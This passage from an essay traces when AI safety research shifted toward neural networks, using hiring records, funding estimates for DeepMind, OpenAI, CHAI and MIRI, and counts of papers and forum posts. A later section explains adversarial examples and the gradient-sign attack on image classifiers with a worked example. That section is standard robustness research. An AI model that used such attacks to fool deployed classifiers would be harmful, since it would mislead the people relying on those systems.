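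## When safety teams hired machine learning researchers

By the time Open Philanthropy made its grants to OpenAI and the Montreal institute in 2017, several leading AI laboratories employed safety researchers. The main groups were DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain (a deep learning laboratory inside Google, then separate from DeepMind) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Each group's first safety paper is easier to date than its first safety team, because the paper came out before any public sign of a team.

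### First papers and first teams

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the company's safety work and spent much of his time on hiring, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. In June 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published a paper on agents that don't learn to resist human interruption. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind* lists no earlier safety paper from the company.

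In November 2016, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group. The reporter could not establish when the group had formed.

Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard, had worked as an engineer at Google and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to sequences of decisions. Leike was a research associate at FHI who worked on how to give agents a good objective. These backgrounds are much closer to deep learning than logic or decision theory is, though they don't necessarily include experience with deep networks. A year later Leike was first author of the gridworld tests, which used deep reinforcement learning agents.

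OpenAI's first safety researchers included a theorist, Paul Christiano, and an established deep learning researcher, Dario Amodei. In 2016, Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, welcomed Christiano in *Team update* as a Berkeley doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety and won prizes for work on optimisation and online learning. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced Amodei as a lead author of Deep Speech 2, a system that came close to human performance on many speech tasks.

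Christiano began as an intern and was a full-time employee by January 2017, when OpenAI had 45 people, according to its *Team update*. The update did not mention a safety team, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the update mostly introduced individuals. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* records that Amodei went on to lead several teams working on long-term safety, but gives no dates. OpenAI was at least planning more safety work by early 2017, since it had first approached Open Philanthropy for safety research funding, before the two agreed on the much larger general grant.

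Three of the six people who wrote the June 2016 agenda (Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané) gave Google Brain as their affiliation, but Brain had no obvious safety team. Olah did not mention a safety group at Google when he announced the agenda, and Amodei had moved to OpenAI by August. Google later merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

CHAI was a named organisation from the start but took longer to hire its own staff. It launched in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, with seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, most of them computer scientists. Russell had not planned to announce such a centre without substantial new funding (Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016)), so the launch date partly reflects when the money arrived. The centre gave a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an early example of its work,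 but that paper had already come out in June. In that approach, a machine tries to help a person while inferring from their behaviour what they want.

Andrew Critch became the first research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in March 2018 (Timelines, *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*). He was one of the three MIRI researchers assigned to machine learning in May 2016, and had then taken leave to help set up the centre. By late 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (CHAI, 2020).

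| Group | First safety paper | First reported safety hire, group or centre | Months after AlexNet | Months after the AlphaGo paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | June 2016, with FHI | November 2016 | 49 | 10 |
| OpenAI | June 2016, as one of several institutions | August 2016 at the latest | 46 | 7 |
| Google Brain | June 2016, the same paper | None in 2016 | – | – |
| CHAI | June 2016, before the launch | August 2016 | 46 | 7 |

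The last two columns show the lag in months to the hire or to the start of the group or centre. Measuring to the papers instead would give all four groups lags of 44 and 5 months, the same as for the June 2016 agenda. The 2015 grants supported two of these papers, on interruption and on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, before the laboratories had visible teams.

### What employers asked for

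MIRI could have hired machine learning researchers earlier, because it was growing. It went from one full-time researcher in 2013 to about half a dozen by the end of 2015. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in 2014, followed by Critch, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Scott Garrabrant in 2015 (MIRI 2016). All six joined after AlexNet and the DQN preprint, so staff hired before the rise of deep learning can't fully explain why MIRI concentrated on logic in 2015.

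MIRI deliberately recruited mathematicians. In about February 2014 it advertised for "math researchers" to work on the theory of Friendly AI, and told them to apply to a research workshop instead of directly for the job. On 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, it advertised for someone to build theorem provers that can reason about programs much like themselves. In *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016), MIRI asked for experience with functional programming, preferably in languages for writing machine-checked proofs such as Agda, Coq or Lean, but did not ask for any machine learning. Two months later it announced that half its team would work on machine learning.

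FHI's requirements were also broad in December 2015, when it sought four researchers whose backgrounds could include computer science, mathematics, economics, technology policy or philosophy (Sandberg (2015), in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*). For a later AI safety post, FHI wanted someone who had contributed to publications in machine learning or a closely related field, though it would consider exceptional people from elsewhere and train them in safety.

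MIRI's recruitment changed more slowly than its May 2016 announcement might suggest. By that October, it had signed two new researchers, both to work mainly on agent foundations, and hoped the next couple would work on machine learning. Taylor, who led the machine learning agenda, described the ideal researcher as someone who can turn parts of a difficult philosophical problem into mathematics.

In 2017 MIRI wanted people with more practical skills. Its *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* invited programmers to reproduce recent machine learning papers and test safety ideas, but treated machine learning experience as a bonus. By December MIRI wanted someone who already had that experience. *ML Living Library Opening* (2017) described a full-time job reading every interesting paper in the field, explaining new results to colleagues and helping engineers whose neural networks didn't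 work. The ideal candidate would have broad and deep knowledge of machine learning, including the mathematics. An institute with many machine learning specialists would have less need for such a person.

CHAI was fairly flexible about applicants' backgrounds. Its first postdoc advertisement, in late 2016, required a doctorate in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics and a record of good published research. CHAI considered a solid understanding of current AI and statistical learning an advantage, and did not expect applicants to have worked on controlling AI before.

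DeepMind seems to have been stricter. In an interview published in March 2018, Leike told Robert Wiblin that DeepMind's technical AI safety team wanted more people with a machine learning doctorate or equivalent experience, and that they were the hardest to find (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). A later DeepMind advertisement, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, required a doctorate in some technical field or equivalent experience, and listed a machine learning doctorate as one of several advantages. Leike may therefore have been describing what he hoped for more than a fixed rule.

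Job advertisements are an uneven record of these changes. MIRI has left many of its old ones on its website. The CHAI advertisement survives in the archive of a mailing list for AI researchers, and the later DeepMind one survives as a copy on a job board, which is more likely to preserve recent posts than those from 2016. The record of OpenAI's early safety hiring is mainly announcements of people who had already joined, which show whom it chose but not what it required. Comparing the number of advertisements from each employer would therefore measure how well people preserved them.

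### How long it takes to train someone

A laboratory that wanted to hire someone with a machine learning doctorate in 2016 needed people who had chosen the field years earlier. A student who decided to enter the field because of AlexNet in October 2012 could apply to American universities that winter, start in autumn 2013 and finish a five-year doctorate in 2018. Someone who finished a five-year doctorate in 2016 would have started in 2011, before AlexNet. British doctorates are usually shorter, but even a four-year doctorate started in autumn 2013 would have ended in 2017.

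Training time explains less of the lag than it would if a doctorate were the only way in, because OpenAI also hired people who had learned deep learning much faster. Among its researchers in 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz had worked on deep learning for a year and Rafał Józefowicz for a year and a half. According to Brockman, Józefowicz had already helped produce the best language model of the time. Tom Brown, who co-authored the paper on the 2017 experiment with human comparisons, had studied computational cognitive science and co-founded a start-up before he joined.

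These people were unusual, and most mathematicians would probably take longer to learn deep learning. Andrychowicz, for example, had won three gold medals in an international programming contest for school pupils. Still, safety organisations were already recruiting gifted mathematicians and programmers. If they had asked some of them to learn deep learning in 2013 or 2014, they might have had competent researchers by 2015 or 2016. MIRI's 2017 engineering internships were partly an attempt to do this. Pay was another obstacle, and MIRI warned applicants that it could not match the salaries at large companies nearby. A shortage of trained people therefore explains the small size of the first teams better than it explains MIRI's preference for logic.

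### The budget estimates

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) is the fullest attempt to quantify this period. Seb Farquhar estimated what organisations spent on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines, and tried to count money in the year when people did the work, not the year of the award. He published the article in February 2017, so its figures for that year are a forecast. His 2017 total of $9.09 million, probably the source of the estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, leaves out Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI because that grant came a month after he published.

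The spreadsheet behind the article has a row for each programme, with amounts in millions of dollars. It labels the four groups' work "Technical Deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning) and MIRI's main budget "Logic".

| Group | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| OpenAI | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Google Brain | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
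| CHAI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Four groups together** | **0.00** | **0.70** | **1.65** | **2.60** |
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

On these numbers, the four groups spent slightly less than MIRI in 2016 and would spend $600,000 more in 2017.

None of the three companies published a safety budget. Farquhar asked researchers roughly how much time people there spent on safety, and multiplied by a rough cost per person that included overheads and computing:

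company's safety spending ≈ full-time researchers × $300,000

The spreadsheet's 2016 estimate for OpenAI is $450,000, based on a guess of one full-time researcher and half of another's time, apparently Christiano and Amodei, at $300,000 per full-time researcher. This is probably too high because both joined during the year. The 2015 estimate of $150,000 is even more doubtful because OpenAI only launched that December. The DeepMind figures are loosely based on Orseau and three new hires, and the Google Brain figures are based on informal conversations suggesting the equivalent of half a researcher.

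The gap in 2016 was $100,000, or a third of the cost of one researcher. An extra half-researcher at any of the companies would put the four groups ahead a year earlier. The next table shows the effects of this and other changes, in millions of dollars.

| Change to the estimates | 2016: four groups / MIRI | 2017: four groups / MIRI | First year ahead of MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 / 1.75 | 2.60 / 2.00 | 2017 |
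| Half a researcher more in 2016 | 1.80 / 1.75 | 2.60 / 2.00 | 2016 |
| DeepMind's three hires count only from November 2016 | 1.20 / 1.75 | 2.60 / 2.00 | 2017 |
| A third of MIRI's 2016 budget counts as machine learning, not logic | 1.65 / 1.17 | 2.60 / 2.00 | 2016 |
| Leave out CHAI | 1.60 / 1.75 | 2.10 / 2.00 | 2017 |
| Leave out CHAI, and half a researcher fewer in 2017 | 1.60 / 1.75 | 1.95 / 2.00 | Not by 2017 |

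The change for DeepMind follows from Farquhar's own remark that most of its new safety staff arrived right at the end of 2016. If its spending had stayed at the 2015 level until then, and three people had joined for the last two months, the 2016 total would be:

$0.40 million + 3 × $0.30 million × 2/12 = $0.55 million

The change for MIRI seems equally reasonable. In October 2016 MIRI was splitting its research time between the 2014 agenda and the machine learning agenda, so "Logic" no longer described its whole budget. Half of the team's time from May to December is about a third of the year's total. We can take this money out of the logic row, but it doesn't count as spending on neural networks, because MIRI's machine learning work was mostly theory. With both changes, the four groups spent $1.20 million in 2016 and MIRI spent $1.17 million on logic, which is too small a difference to tell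 who spent more.

CHAI is also a difficult case because researchers can study cooperative inverse reinforcement learning without a neural network, so the deep reinforcement learning label may not fit. If it does, $500,000 could easily be too low for 2017. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year with full funding. Open Philanthropy was more cautious. It gave a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

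### Ahead of MIRI, but not yet a majority

The four groups could overtake MIRI without making up a majority of the field. Farquhar's spreadsheet also includes the university projects that the Future of Life Institute funded, and his total for technical safety work is $4.66 million in 2016 and $5.66 million in 2017. The four groups' share was 35% in 2016 and, by his forecast, 46% in 2017. Adding the institute's three neural-network projects raises the 2017 share to 47%. The share exceeds half, at 51%, only if the institute's four projects on machine learning in general are also counted.

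The forecast also left out Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, which Open Philanthropy began to fund in July 2017 at about $600,000 a year. Including half a year of that grant would bring deep learning's share to almost exactly 50%, excluding the projects on machine learning in general.

Headcount gives a later date than spending. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows. Farquhar thought DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain between half and one and a half. If that range applies to each of the two, the three companies together had between four and seven, no more than MIRI. Budgets exaggerate the companies' share because their researchers cost more. Farquhar noted that when someone on a small grant moved to OpenAI, the cost in his estimates could rise about tenfold. Several researchers moved from non-profits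 and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, so part of the apparent growth in spending came from paying the same people larger salaries.

Farquhar's figures, taken as they stand, show the four groups overtaking MIRI in spending in 2017. That was between four and a little over five years after AlexNet, three to four years after the DQN preprint, and one to two years after the AlphaGo paper. The lag until a majority of spending had shifted is at least as long. A majority of researchers is also unlikely to have shifted before 2017, because MIRI still had more staff at the end of 2016.

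## What counts of papers and forum posts show

The companies did not publish their safety budgets, but papers and forum posts are public, and several groups have counted them. Most wanted to know how fast safety research was growing. None of the counts directly gives the share of each year's safety research that concerned neural networks, which is needed to calculate a majority lag.

### When safety research grew

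For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases (Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar) for papers from 1985 to 2019. They wrote 13 queries on different topics. The general query was "AI safety" or "safe AI", while the one on ethics also matched papers that mentioned "friendly AI", or "superintelligence" together with "risk". They adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They found that research rose markedly from 2015, with work on making AI systems interpretable contributing the most.

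Juric and colleagues also counted keywords. "Deep learning" appeared 1,910 times, ahead of decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems (929) and knowledge-based systems (636). We can't use these counts to work out deep learning's share of the papers or when the field turned to it, because the totals cover 35 years and one paper can have several keywords. The queries were also skewed towards neural networks. The query on robustness was only "adversarial examples", a phrase that comes mostly from neural network research. Juric and colleagues left out verification because they could not find a query that gave clean results, and formal verification was one of the main alternatives to work on neural networks in the 2015 grants.

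Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Scopus and Web of Science on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term such as "machine learning" or "AGI", a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They found 2,666 papers this way and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383. The number of papers per year grew from 2016, and they assume deep learning was part of the reason but did not test this.

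A narrower review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), examined 85 papers in full and found that regular publishing began around 2015. It found no clear trend in the balance between theory and methods. Kirchner and colleagues, who combined preprints with forum posts, saw rapid growth from 2017.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts a far wider range of work as AI safety research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists gender bias and data poisoning among the main themes.

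Two counts from 2026 used language models to classify conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Silva covered ten conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covered three of them, starting a year earlier.

| Count | Texts | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Papers from 13 database queries | 1985–2019 | Marked rise from 2015 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 707 preprints and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts | To March 2022 | From under 20 texts a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022 |
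| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed | To November 2023 | Growth from 2016 |
| ETO | About 45,000 articles | 2018–2023 | Up 312% |
| Silva | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Safety rose from 34 papers (0.5%) to 1,282 (6.4%) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 papers from three conferences | 2019–2026 | Safety rose from 9 papers (0.3%) to 999 (8.3%) |

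The studies that go back far enough all show growth beginning between 2015 and 2017, though they define safety differently. This fits the dates of the first grants and machine learning agendas. But a field can grow tenfold and keep the same mix of subjects, so we can't tell from any of this when neural networks became the main subject.

### What the conference papers were about

The two conference counts also sort safety papers by topic. In Silva's data, the number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly the same, at six in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282.

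Interpretability and closely related work made up 19 of the 34 papers in 2020. Attacks, defences and similar topics probably accounted for six more. Most research on these topics is about neural networks, although Silva did not label it that way. Most conference safety papers were therefore very likely about neural networks by 2020, which would make the majority lag at most about eight years from AlexNet and four from AlphaGo. The lag could be much shorter, since the data start in 2020.

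The topic labels are not very stable. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists adversarial robustness, not interpretability, as the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, even though both projects used DeepSeek models on overlapping sets of papers. The disagreement hardly matters here, because both topics are mainly about neural networks.

A bigger problem is that most of these conferences are about machine learning, so someone working on decision theory had less reason to submit there. Juric and colleagues also point out that much safety research appears only on blogs, and MIRI decided not to publish most of its work. A count of conference papers would therefore have shown few on agent foundations even when most of the AI risk community was working on it.

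Another database from 2026 also starts too late, with no papers from before 2020. Anthropic's model Claude read and tagged its close to 4,000 safety papers. The database's maker began with about 350 papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them, so it probably misses a good deal of work outside this citation network, including most blog posts.

### How Kirchner and colleagues grouped the texts

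Kirchner and colleagues come closest to covering the right period and the right people. They did not choose the topics in advance. A language model called SPECTER turned each text's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the researchers used the opening paragraphs instead.

They then used an algorithm called *k*-means to sort the texts into five groups. It starts with five points, assigns every text to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its texts, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. This makes the following total as small as the algorithm can get it:

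total = Σ (distance from a text to the centre of its group)²

Adding more groups can always reduce the total, so researchers have to choose how many to use. Kirchner and colleagues chose five and acknowledge that this number is partly subjective. They named each group by looking at who wrote its texts, then checked the name against the group's most common words.

| Group | Texts | Share | Subject |
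|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | Systems that act, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Formal and conceptual work, including agent foundations |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Politics, economics and policy |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | Working out what people want |

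The shares are approximate, since the groups add up to 3,201 texts and the two sources to only 2,845.

Tool alignment is the group most clearly about neural networks, and its common words include "neural network", "GPT" and "dataset". Much of the agent alignment group is probably about neural networks too, because by then researchers often used them for reinforcement learning. Together, the two groups make up 36% of the texts.

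Kirchner and colleagues describe alignment foundations as the historical origin of the field. Since there were fewer than 20 texts in 2017, both neural-network groups must have grown mostly after that. Their paper plots each group's share by year but gives no numbers, so the exact year when any group overtook another is uncertain.

Most of the texts date from after 2017, so if neural networks had passed one half in 2018 and stayed there, their share of the whole collection should be close to half or above it, not 36%. The majority in preprints and forum posts therefore probably came after 2018, a majority lag of more than six years from AlexNet, if it came before March 2022 at all. The value alignment group could change this conclusion. Paul Christiano is one of its most frequent authors, and if most of its texts were about neural networks, the total share would pass one half.

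A few people also have a large effect on these numbers. The five most frequent authors in alignment foundations wrote at most 444 of its 988 texts (45%), or fewer if they wrote some together. The top five in tool alignment wrote at most 13% of its texts. Counting researchers instead of texts would therefore give neural networks a larger share.

### Where the Alignment Forum came from

About three quarters of the texts in Kirchner and colleagues' two main sources are Alignment Forum posts, and the forum's early posts were not a fair sample of what safety researchers were writing.

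MIRI publicly launched the forum's predecessor in March 2015, after several months of private use. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) described the site as a place for technical discussion of MIRI's research agenda and similar problems. It listed eight of the posts so far, one of which mentioned machine learning in its title. A comment thread, *New forum for MIRI research*, quotes an early rule that made a subject off-topic if nobody could yet "usefully formalize" it or model it mathematically. After a reader objected to the rule, its writer replaced it with a broader list of subjects connected to MIRI's research.

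The rules changed in 2018, when the AI Alignment Forum opened, first as a test version on 10 July and then in full on 29 October (EA Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*). *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that agent foundations was only one approach, and that researchers who took other approaches needed to be in touch with each other. The organisers invited the members and copied over some LessWrong posts they thought were a good fit. The site received a burst of posts in its first days because participants in a MIRI summer programme had spent a day writing up their ideas.

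Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the old forum would close and that the new one would import everything on it. A dataset of Alignment Forum posts can therefore contain posts from before 2018. However, those earlier posts came from a forum that MIRI had set up to discuss a research agenda with no topic devoted to neural networks.

If a count of these posts showed the neural-network share jumping in 2018, safety researchers might have changed their minds that year, or people who had been writing about neural networks elsewhere might have started posting on the forum because it now welcomed them. Christiano, for instance, had been writing about machine learning on his own blog since 2015. Leaving out such writing makes the share too low before 2018, so the shift looks later and more sudden than it was.

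Kirchner and colleagues doubt that using only two sources caused a strong bias, because authors often cross-post or announce their blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum. This is reasonable for later years, but it mostly doesn't apply to the years before the forum existed.

### A study that would answer the question

Most of the texts needed are public. The study should run from about 2010 to 2022, starting early enough to show what safety researchers wrote before AlexNet.

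A study could start its collection of papers with the database that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020. They tried to include nearly everything that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, which came to about 360 items, and the database also has about 570 others. Earlier papers would have to come from the publication lists of MIRI, FHI and the 2015 grant winners. For posts, the study should take every LessWrong post and filter for safety, instead of relying on posts that someone selected later. It should add the old MIRI forum and the personal blogs of people who worked on safety, and record where each text came from so that the results can leave out imported posts.

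Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance but change the date when a journal or conference publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017, but they count it under 2020. A few papers like this would make the older research seem to have lasted longer than it did, so the study should date every paper by when it first became public.

Researchers disagree about which papers count as safety research. Silva's first screening of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety put 27% in that class and 32% in general machine learning. The study could use a narrow and a broad definition and report a date for each. *TAI safety research*, a public dataset that labels whether each paper is research on the safety of transformative AI, could help test the study's filter for safety papers.

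A language model would then give each text one of four labels: neural networks, machine learning in general, another kind of AI or none in particular, and unclear. It should base the label on what the text discusses, not on what the text later turned out to be relevant to. Readers today can easily mistake a 2014 post about an agent that seizes control of its own reward for one about deep reinforcement learning. Hiding the date and author from the model would help a little.

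**Checking the labels.** Silva had a second model label a sample of the papers, and one author then judged the cases where the two models disagreed. This is a cheap way to find mistakes, but it misses every paper on which both models made the same mistake. A random sample is safer. People could label 100 papers and 100 posts from each year without seeing the model's answers, or all of them in years with fewer. The estimate for a year would be:

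share = model's share for all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

A label is 1 for a text about neural networks and 0 otherwise. If people and the model disagree on a fraction *d* of the *n* sampled texts, the 95% margin of error is at most about:

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

With 100 texts and 10% disagreement, the margin of error is 6 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 10 points when the true share is near one half. Drawing a new sample each year also allows for error rates that change over time. If the share rose slowly, the year it passed one half could still be uncertain by a year or two.

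Two people should label some of the same texts, and the study should correct their agreement for chance. In a year when 95% of posts had nothing to do with neural networks, two careless labellers who always answered "no" would agree every time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Silva's two models agreed on 85% of papers when they classified whether safety or ethics was a main concern. Most papers met this criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance, and κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

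The study could record the year each author first wrote about safety. This would distinguish newcomers who had always worked on neural networks from people who had moved to them from logic. The study could also then count people instead of texts, so that a few prolific writers could not determine the result.

To find the excess lag behind mainstream AI, the same model with the same instructions should label a random sample of ordinary AI papers from the same years. The choice of outlet could easily determine the result. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) found that AI journals lean towards subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, and conferences towards robotics and deep learning. Safety papers from conferences should therefore be compared with AI papers from conferences, preferably from a broad conference such as AAAI. Almost any other field would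 look late compared with NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems). Forum posts are harder to match because mainstream researchers had no close equivalent to LessWrong, so it may be best to calculate the excess lag for papers only.

No published study seems to have done all of this. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, covering both papers and posts over most of the period, but they had no label for neural networks and no random sample of mainstream AI. Their comparison set of 1,679 AI papers included only papers that safety papers had cited, so it would be a poor guide to AI research as a whole. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that a truly comprehensive analysis would include the forums, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists preprints and forum posts as possible extensions. The code for that project is public, so the largest remaining task would probably be making a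 few thousand labels by hand.

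## Safety-relevant deep learning research done by others before 2018

Which papers count as safety research matters most for the years just after AlexNet. MIRI was still working on logic then, but researchers at universities and technology companies had begun to study how neural networks fail. Their first papers came out in November and December 2013, 13 and 14 months after the ImageNet results. Most of these researchers did not mention advanced AI, and several were trying to understand networks to build better ones.

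### Looking inside image networks

AlexNet worked very well, but nobody could fully explain why. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without an explanation, people could improve such networks only by trial and error. They trained a similar network and chose one of its feature detectors, a group of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. They set the activity of all the other detectors in that layer to zero, then ran the network's operations roughly in reverse, back to pixels, to produce a picture of what had activated the detector.

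Detectors in early layers responded to corners and edges, and those in later layers to dogs' faces or whole keyboards. One late detector responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was detecting the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also moved a grey square across photographs to see which parts the network relied on. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball".

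Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to find flaws in AlexNet's first two layers. By fixing these and combining several networks, they reduced the top-5 error to 14.8%, compared with AlexNet's 16.4% on the same training data.

A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described two simpler methods. For the first, they started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the network gave a high score to a chosen category, such as "goose". For the second, they calculated how strongly each pixel of a real photograph affected the score, which produced a map of the pixels that mattered most. They used these maps to find objects in photographs, although the network's training data didn't include object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner, which was trained on marked locations.

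### Adversarial examples

Also in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a stranger failure in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choice, and found one every time. The altered photographs looked unchanged to a person, but AlexNet labelled a series of them "ostrich". Such inputs became known as adversarial examples.

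The changes lowered accuracy far more than random noise did. On images of handwritten digits, with brightness from 0 to 1, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%.

Adversarial examples also worked on networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data. They made adversarial examples for one, increased the strength of the changes to 0.1, and tried them on the other, which got 43% wrong. Random noise of the same strength caused an error rate of only 2.7%. An attacker might therefore be able to fool a network without access to it.

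The same paper cast doubt on inspecting a network by looking for the input that most strongly activates a single unit, a method Muehlhauser had described in his August 2013 post for MIRI. The images that most strongly activated one unit had something in common, but so did the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of units. Individual units might therefore not be the right parts to study.

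### How the gradient-sign attack works

The search in the 2013 paper was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster attack. The attack keeps the weights fixed and works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε*, in whichever direction increases the error:

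*x*_adv = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *J* the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives how fast the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only whether each of these values is positive or negative, so no pixel changes by more than *ε*.

The reason this works is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose also that a photograph of a cat has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the total is +1.

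The attack darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.004 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. This is about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, so nobody would notice. Each change lowers the total by only 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0002, but they all push in the same direction:

change in total = −0.0002 × 10,000 = −2

The total falls from +1 to −1, so the model outputs "dog". With the usual conversion to probabilities, its confidence in "cat" drops from 73% to 27%.

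If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.004 at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically change by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times less than under the attack. The attack's effect also grows with the number of pixels, so in an image of 100 pixels with weights of the same size, it would change the total by only 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits with *ε* = 0.25. This is a large change, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. A simple model without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, and its error on altered images fell to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%.

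They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This is now doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model but at best partly explains why deep networks are vulnerable.

### Stereotypes, overconfidence and proof

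Other researchers studied failures that occur without an attacker. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from text. Subtracting one word's list from another's can capture a relationship between the words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In an embedding learned from Google News, "man" minus "woman" was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

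From ten pairs such as "she" and "he", they calculated a direction *g* that captured most of the difference in gender. They then removed this component from each word *w* that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse":

*w*_new = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

They also rescaled the result and evened out pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Most raters judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the correction, and 6% afterwards. The corrected embedding did about as well as the original on standard language tests.

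In October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* showed that a network's own probabilities could help reveal its mistakes. The top probability tended to be lower for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers. In a network that sorted photographs into ten categories, a correct answer had a higher probability than an incorrect one 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities could not be taken at face value, since a digit classifier given random noise assigned an average probability of 91% to its top choice. But a system could still use them to pass its least confident cases to a person. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reported that this simple method was still not easy to beat.

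Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured how far confidence differs from accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. They sorted answers into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

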